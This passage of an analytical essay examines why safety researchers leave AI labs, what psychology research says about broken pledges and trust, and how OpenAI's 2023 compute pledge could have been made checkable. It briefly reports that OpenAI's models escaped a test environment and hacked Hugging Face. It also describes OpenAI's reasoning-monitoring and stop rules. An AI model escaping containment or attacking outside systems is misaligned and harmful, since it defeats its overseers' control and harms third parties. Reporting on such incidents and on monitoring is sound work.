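The crisis and the compute shortage are hard to separate as causes, because most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November. Both would also lead people who care about safety to leave in the following months. But Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Krueger worked on governance or policy and didn't need the compute. All three left by late May 2024, around the same time as the technical researchers. The change in who controlled the company explains their departures, at least, better than the shortage does.

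Salib, a law professor, went further in an essay written a week after Leike resigned. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem that those who left cared about most, so they would leave only if the company had abandoned safety or they were deluded. His argument rules out some alternatives fairly well, such as that they were clinging to an obsolete team, because Leike and Sutskever could have had prestigious jobs making models more capable. But it leaves out the possibility that another lab was an equally good place to do safety research, and within months Leike and Schulman were both at Anthropic.

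The crisis can't account for people who left in 2026, least of all those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Shares and silence

OpenAI's exit terms probably did not drive people out, since they make leaving more expensive, but they do affect what the public hears. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Gwern, an essayist and critic of the company, wrote that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former staff to sell their vested shares.

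In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the letter and notes how few details the signatories gave. The agreements may have kept them quiet, or they may have had less to tell. The silence of the six leavers on Goldman's list is ambiguous in the same way, and some of them may have resented the compute shortage. Complaining about chips would also require a leaver to describe internal budgets, which is riskier than giving a general warning about AI.

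Shares can also make it easier to quit. As the labs' valuations rose, more researchers could afford to give up a salary, so protest resignations could increase even if grievances did not. Commenters quoted by 凤凰网 proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold.

Coxon's case supports both sides. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, which counts against the idea that people time their departures to vesting dates. But he kept his OpenAI shares, agreed that they were "blood money", and didn't say how much they were worth.

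### Offers from rivals

Anthropic hired Leike, Schulman and Markov. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may be leaving because of a shortage of compute, because Anthropic made a better offer, or both. These reasons overlap, since the better offer may include more compute.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) includes this passage and sensibly warns that candidates have a reason to cite such practices to look like a good cultural fit. Amodei also has a reason to believe them, since their account supports his strategy. If he is even partly right, though, rivals attract staff with the same ideological currency that a safety pledge offers. A lab that breaks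 its pledge then becomes less able to compete for staff, and some of what looks like poaching would be an effect of the breach.

Some safety staff left for policy work, a nonprofit or poetry rather than for a competitor. Departures also aren't always permanent. Madry announced in October 2026 that he would return to OpenAI, five months after leaving. In posts quoted by La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he called his absence "more of a sabbatical", and Altman thanked him for accepting "our request" to work on safety and security. Coxon told a Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab.

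### Who resigns in public

Resignations that reach the news are a skewed sample of departures. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Coxon's resignation post set off a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. An engineer who left the same week because she couldn't get enough chips would not have drawn such attention, so a tally of stated reasons gives too much weight to extinction risk and too little to budgets.

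Public resignations have also become a familiar form. Robinson opened his essay in The Atlantic by calling his news "something of a cliché", as quoted in Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, and said he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". Seeing others publish resignation letters probably makes it easier to write one, which could lead to more letters without more departures.

Departures can easily cluster by chance, as one week in February 2026 shows. Sharma left Anthropic, Hitzig left OpenAI, and two cofounders left Elon Musk's company xAI. Sharma wrote about interconnected crises, Hitzig wrote about advertising, and the xAI pair posted friendly farewells. No single event at one lab could have set off all four exits, though Tech Brew reported them together as "loud quitting" and saw a common thread in ethical concerns.

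Employees who agree with the critics but stay get less coverage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He still worked there when he wrote this, as did Samuel Marks, who posted a similar thread. Nolan also mentions a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading labs asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories far outnumber the dozen or so prominent resignations, which suggests that concerned staff speak up far more often than they leave.

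### What the labs replied

OpenAI responded to Goldman's article that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. It did not dispute Kokotajlo's count in the published reply. When Brundage left, a spokesperson wished him well. Brundage said the company had offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work, but he hadn't decided whether to accept because the help might compromise his independence.

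After Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor as head of safety systems, left, WIRED quoted an OpenAI executive named Chen saying safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development". OpenAI made a similar case for breaking up the Superalignment team in 2024. The argument may be right, but integration makes safety resources harder to count, since no separate team has a budget that outsiders or staff could compare with a pledge. In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Nolan's article quotes no official reply from Anthropic to Coxon.

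OpenAI's most contested exits were dismissals. In autumn 2026 it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Earlier in the year OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, over an allegation of sexual discrimination that she denies. These cases can't count as resignations, and they complicate any test of whether protesters go on to leave, because nobody will know whether these four would have resigned.

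### The verdict on each prediction

The May 2024 resignations helped to inspire the five predictions, so the table gives more weight to later departures.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The people with the best outside offers leave first | Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, but Kokotajlo, a less famous governance researcher, left before them and Schulman, a cofounder, after them | Unproven. The known order gives it little support, and nobody has published a staff list with leaving dates |
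| Departures bunch after a jarring event rather than starting with the first shortfall | The shortage began in 2023, while most of the named exits came in the four months from May 2024, after the two leaders resigned and OpenAI closed the team. Kokotajlo described the exodus as slow and steady | Partly supported. The team's closure may have pushed people out regardless of any breach |
| Some people protest before they go | Leike argued with executives over priorities. Turner rallied more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent managers a 25-page proposal. Robinson thought that changing OpenAI from inside was next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* | Supported for a few well-known people. Most who protest seem to stay |
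| Leavers continue the same work elsewhere | Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, Sutskever founded a company, and Brundage planned to join or start a policy nonprofit. Sharma turned to poetry | Mostly supported, but without the needed comparison with product engineers who left at the same time |
| Some people stay and do less | Kokotajlo said that some who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. No public evidence covers their effort | Untested |

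## Explaining, renegotiating and rewording a safety pledge

Most people who perceive a breach are still in the same job a year later, so a lab that falls short on a safety pledge usually has to keep working with the people it disappointed. It can explain the shortfall, make up for it, change the pledge, or say nothing and hope few people notice.

### Excuses and justifications

Explanations help on average. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) pools 54 samples and finds that explanations strongly affect how fair people think a decision was and whether they cooperate, retaliate or withdraw. The effects were larger after bad outcomes and when benefits, relationships or moral questions were at stake. A refused request for safety compute involves all of these.

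Excuses helped more than justifications. With an excuse, the decision-maker claims that he couldn't have done otherwise, for example because a supplier shipped half the chips the lab ordered. With a justification, he accepts responsibility but argues that he was right, for example because the product launch that took the chips pays for everyone's research. Fairness theory, on which the analysis relies, offers a reason for the difference. People judge a bad outcome partly by asking whether the person responsible could have acted differently, and whether he should have. If the team believes an excuse, they accept that he couldn't have, but a justification concedes that he could have, so they can still argue about whether he should have.

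An AI lab can nearly always take chips from other projects, so an honest explanation will usually be a justification, the less effective kind. An executive might be tempted to present a choice as a necessity, but the team may realize this is untrue once somebody looks at what the product teams received. Shapiro (1991), in *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, studied people who had learned that someone had deceived them. How far an explanation reduced their disapproval and unforgiveness depended on its type, how badly the deceit had affected them, whether they found the explanation adequate, and how honest they thought the explainer was.

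The workplace evidence is thinner. Lester, Kickul and Bergmann (2007), in *Managing employee perceptions of the psychological contract over time*, asked employees how adequately their employer explained its decisions and, six months later, how well it had kept its promises. The results supported a link between the two. But trust may partly explain that link, since employees who trust their employer may be quicker to accept its explanations and to believe that it kept its word, as Robinson's study of new managers suggests.

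An experiment can avoid that problem, but the first to test explanations after a breach of this kind had discouraging results. Achnak, Schippers and Vantilborgh (2021), in *To deny, to justify, or to apologize*, promised Belgian psychology students €0.10 for each token they earned by solving number puzzles. Halfway through, the experimenter told 86 of them that they would no longer be paid for their performance but had to continue. After another set of puzzles, some of the 86 heard a denial, an apology or one of two justifications, and the rest heard nothing. Their heart rates rose briefly after the announcement, but no explanation had a significant effect on their recovery.

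One of the justifications was a temporary cause outside the experimenter's control, which most other researchers would call an excuse, so the experiment did include the kind of explanation that works best in the pooled studies. But its groups had only 16 to 19 people each, and a simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The students also reported no increase in stress, so there was little for an explanation to reduce.

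In a follow-up with 90 students, reported in *Examining how different social account timings influence stress resolution* (Achnak, Rigotti and Vantilborgh, 2022), some heard the explanation at once, some after one more block of puzzles, some after two, and some never. Timing influenced how their heart rates recovered. But a block lasted about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an executive should explain a shortage within a day or within a quarter.

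### Recovery takes more than one form

Tomprou, Rousseau and Hansen (2015), in *The psychological contracts of violation victims*, built a model of what happens to people who stay after a violation. It has four possible outcomes:

- Thriving: the exchange becomes better than it was before, as when a lab delivers the missing chips and gives the team a say in future allocations.
- Reactivation: the exchange returns to what it was.
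- Impairment: the employee goes on working but expects less from the lab.
- Dissolution: she no longer believes there is a working exchange, even if she still has the job.

In this model, an employee tries to close the gap between what the lab owes her and what it has delivered, and she cares about how fast the gap closes as well as how large it is. Suppose a team is 600 chips short and expects the lab to make up the shortfall at 100 a month. If only 50 arrive each month, the team will be frustrated even though the shortfall is shrinking. If 150 arrive, it may be pleased while it is still hundreds short. A lab that promises a fast recovery and delivers a slow one could therefore do more harm than if it had promised a slow one at the start.

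Solinger, Hofmans and colleagues, in *Bouncing back from psychological contract breach*, tracked employees' commitment to their organization over time to explore what the four outcomes imply for how commitment recovers. But a lab can lose more than commitment. A safety researcher might become as attached to her colleagues and her work as she was before, and still not believe the next figure an executive announces.

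### Seven rounds with a partner who broke his word

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured that kind of belief with a trust game played for money. Each of their 262 participants played seven rounds with a partner they never met. In each round, the participant got $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. At the end, the researchers paid each participant their earnings from one round drawn at random.

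The partner was fictional, and the researchers had decided in advance that he would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants got a note from him promising to return $12, and the other half got no note. Before the third round, some participants in each half got a new promise to return $9 every time, some got an apology ("I really screwed up"), some got both, and some got neither.

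The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, on the chance that a participant would pass the money. The third row combines two of the published estimates.

| What the partner had written | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises in rounds 1 and 2, then nothing, compared with no notes at all | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| A new promise before round 3, with no earlier false promises | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
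| A new promise before round 3, after the false promises | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| An apology before round 3, with no earlier false promises | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Participants who had received no notes regained trust in their partner once he started returning money. Those he had lied to regained it more slowly and ended up trusting him less. A new promise at first helped a partner a lot if he had only been selfish, but did little to help one who had already broken his word. The apology made no significant difference, perhaps because it offered neither an explanation nor any money back.

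Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", which depends on a fitted curve. For rounds 3 to 6 they estimated

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a + A − B × e^(−d(r − 3))

r is the round and a is how trusting the person is initially. A sets the level that trust approaches in the long run, B is how far below that level trust starts in round 3, and d is the speed of recovery. "Never" means the long-run level is lower for people who were deceived. The experiment observed only four such rounds, so the long run is an extrapolation. The estimated loss of 37 points has a standard error of 17, so the true loss could be anything from a few points to about 70.

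Both halves of the participants received the same money from the partner, but he had made a promise to only one half. The library and puzzle experiments lacked this comparison, so this experiment is the best evidence that a broken promise does more harm than no promise, at least to trust. Montes and Zweig found that promises had a negligible effect, but they measured feelings of violation and intentions. A promise might make someone no angrier about a shortfall but still make them slower to believe the next promise.

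Two differences limit how well this result applies to a lab. The false promises were lies from the start, whereas an executive may have meant to deliver. The false notes also raised the share of people who passed their money in the second round by about 35 percentage points, so more of the deceived participants gave up $6 and got nothing back. That loss, rather than the broken promise, could explain part of the lasting damage. But the design made trust easier to recover than it would be in real life, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. A researcher who has resigned won't see whether the lab later treats her old team better.

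The lying partner would also have stayed ahead of the silent one in earnings until about the sixth or seventh round, based on either the paper's table or its text, which give somewhat different figures. A doubtful pledge can likewise help a lab for one hiring season.

### Taking back a pledge in the open

*A dynamic phase model of psychological contract processes* treats renegotiation and repair as separate phases of a psychological contract. A lab's executives can renegotiate as soon as they realize they can't or won't deliver the chips they promised a safety team, but once the team discovers the shortfall, the executives can only repair the damage.

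If the lab tells its staff in March that it will not keep its pledge, a researcher with an outside offer can take it, a recruit can decide with accurate information, and the team can plan smaller experiments. If the lab reneges silently, they may all go on relying on the pledge until the following winter. They receive the same chips either way, but in the second case they also lose most of a year and have a reason to doubt whatever the lab announces next.

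Openly withdrawing a pledge doesn't cancel what the lab owes people who have already relied on it, for example by taking a lower salary. To fully renegotiate the bargain, the lab would have to offer those people something, not just announce new terms. Achnak and colleagues cite research in which efforts to restore trust worked better when they included money and a sincere apology. Money can repay the salary people gave up, though it can't bring back the lost research.

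Anthropic openly withdrew a pledge when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it published a rewritten version without its earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased the restrictions to avoid slowing down, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

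That reason is a justification. Anthropic could still pause alone, but if its rivals are close behind, a pause might only give the lead to a less careful company. Critics can reply that a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a serious disadvantage, as it would in a close race, and that the new condition removes the commitment in those cases.

Staff at least knew about the change, so an employee who had joined because of the old commitment could read the new text, decide whether she had been let down, and act on it. Zarkesh's letter criticizing the change is weak evidence of how the rest of the company took the news, because she had already decided to leave. In mid-August The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, maintained that it didn't need to pause work on its most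 capable models as long as its safeguards held. Such a report gives staff evidence to argue about, but it doesn't commit the company to stop at any particular point.

OpenAI kept a safety pledge and reopened it in the same month. Its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached a "critical" level of risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In August 2026, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Its models had also broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while other research and product work continued. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

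The trust game suggests that a sacrifice like this should do more for the company's credibility than another promise. But OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework. Employees who had relied on the commitment to pause will be able to compare the old text with the new one, which they could not do with the 2023 compute pledge because its schedule was unwritten.

### OpenAI's other 20%

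The August announcement also included a 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring, in which AI systems read models' step-by-step reasoning during training and testing and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra. OpenAI said the monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as quoted by The Next Web. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it.

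So the 20% is a surcharge on certain work, and its size depends on how much of that work there is. If a share m of the company's compute is under monitoring, then monitoring takes up

share of all compute = 0.2m ÷ (1 + 0.2m)

| Compute under monitoring, before the surcharge | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use less than a fifth of its compute. The company did not disclose how much it monitors. Forlini describes the 20% figure as an extra burden on "aspects of training", which could be read as 20% of whole training runs, but OpenAI's own wording is narrower. If half of a run's compute goes to inference, adding 20% to that half would add 10% to the run.

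Researchers also can't use monitoring compute for experiments. It goes to checking other teams' runs, and it shrinks when those runs do. If the company pauses a large run, the monitoring for that run stops too, just when a safety team might have most use for spare chips. Monitoring is still spending on safety, and OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost on to customers. But a lab could meet much of a loosely worded promise of "20% for safety" by monitoring its products and training runs, without giving its safety researchers anything more.

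A different statement in the same announcement is a closer successor to the 2023 pledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI is increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. This is the kind of research the Superalignment team wanted to do. But the company gave no figure, and an increase from 1% to 1.1% would make the statement true. Staff who do this work have been promised more compute, but neither they nor OpenAI could later show whether they received what was promised.

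OpenAI was much more precise about its alarms. If monitoring flags a run, the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must stop the run. A researcher on duty could tell from the log whether the company had followed the rule.

### A pledge that both sides can check

A compute pledge can be that precise. The table compares the 2023 pledge with terms that would let OpenAI and its researchers agree on whether OpenAI had kept it.

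| Term | In the 2023 pledge | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "The compute we've secured to date" | A total on a stated date, in units that staff can count |
| Period | Four years, without a schedule | An amount for each quarter |
| Hardware | Not mentioned | An adjustment for speed, and a minimum share of new chips |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment, by any team | A list of what doesn't count |
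| Owner | Sutskever and Leike signed, but their team was to receive the compute | An executive who controls the allocations |
| Reporting | Not mentioned | A regular count, open to all staff |
| Revision | Not mentioned | Notice, reasons, and compensation for people who relied on it |

A pledge rewritten along these lines might have read as follows. The amounts and dates are invented, and the wording is based on the strictest reading of the original, in which the team holds the full 20% once it has had time to grow.

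> On 5 July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, counting chips in use and on firm order and adjusting for their speed. The Superalignment team will have 5 units from October 2023, 10 from April 2024, and 20 from October 2024 until the end of June 2027, whatever the company buys in the meantime. At least half will be on the newest type of chip that any other research team uses. Compute used for monitoring and product testing does not count toward these amounts. The chief technology officer is responsible for delivery, and every quarter she will report to all staff the units delivered, the units used, and each request she refused, with the reason. The team may lend out units it isn't using and recall them within two weeks. OpenAI may reduce these amounts only after 90 days' notice and a written explanation. Any member of the team may leave within those 90 days and keep the shares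 due to vest over the following six months. If OpenAI closes the team, the remaining compute passes to other named teams on the same terms.

Under this wording, the team would have known by January 2024 whether it was getting its 5 units, and nobody could have argued about whether 20% meant 5% a year. Leike expected the team to need time to learn how to use so much compute, so the amounts start low and the team can lend out idle chips. Because a unit is a hundredth of an undisclosed total, the company could publish the pledge without revealing how many chips it owns. Outsiders would need an auditor to check the total, but the team's researchers could count their own chips.

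These terms wouldn't stop an executive from reneging, but they would make a shortfall plainly a broken promise, not a possible misunderstanding. That is good for the researchers, but it gives a lab's lawyers a strong reason to advise against signing such terms.

The serious objection to precise pledges is therefore that labs will stop making pledges. A lab that has watched journalists measure OpenAI against its 20% pledge may decide it is safer not to give a number, and OpenAI's unquantified statement of August 2026 would fit that decision. Safety teams would then lose the figure they could cite in budget meetings. Pause commitments have a similar problem. The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety standard, not a fixed delay. A lab whose policy specified a two-week pause could keep its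 word and still resume too early, but labs might be afraid to publish a demanding standard instead.

Labs can partly address this by making smaller promises that they intend to keep. On the 100-unit scale, even a firm promise of 5 units would probably have given the Superalignment team more than insiders say it got. Smaller promises are easier to keep, and results from the trust game suggest that keeping a promise matters more than how generous it sounds.

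Researchers also have some power over whether labs make such promises. If Amodei is right that recruits choose Anthropic partly for its responsible practices, a lab that promises nothing will lose some of the people it wants. A researcher with several offers can ask a lab to put a number of chips, a start date and the name of the responsible executive in her offer letter, without waiting for a public pledge. If the lab refuses, she learns something useful before she signs.
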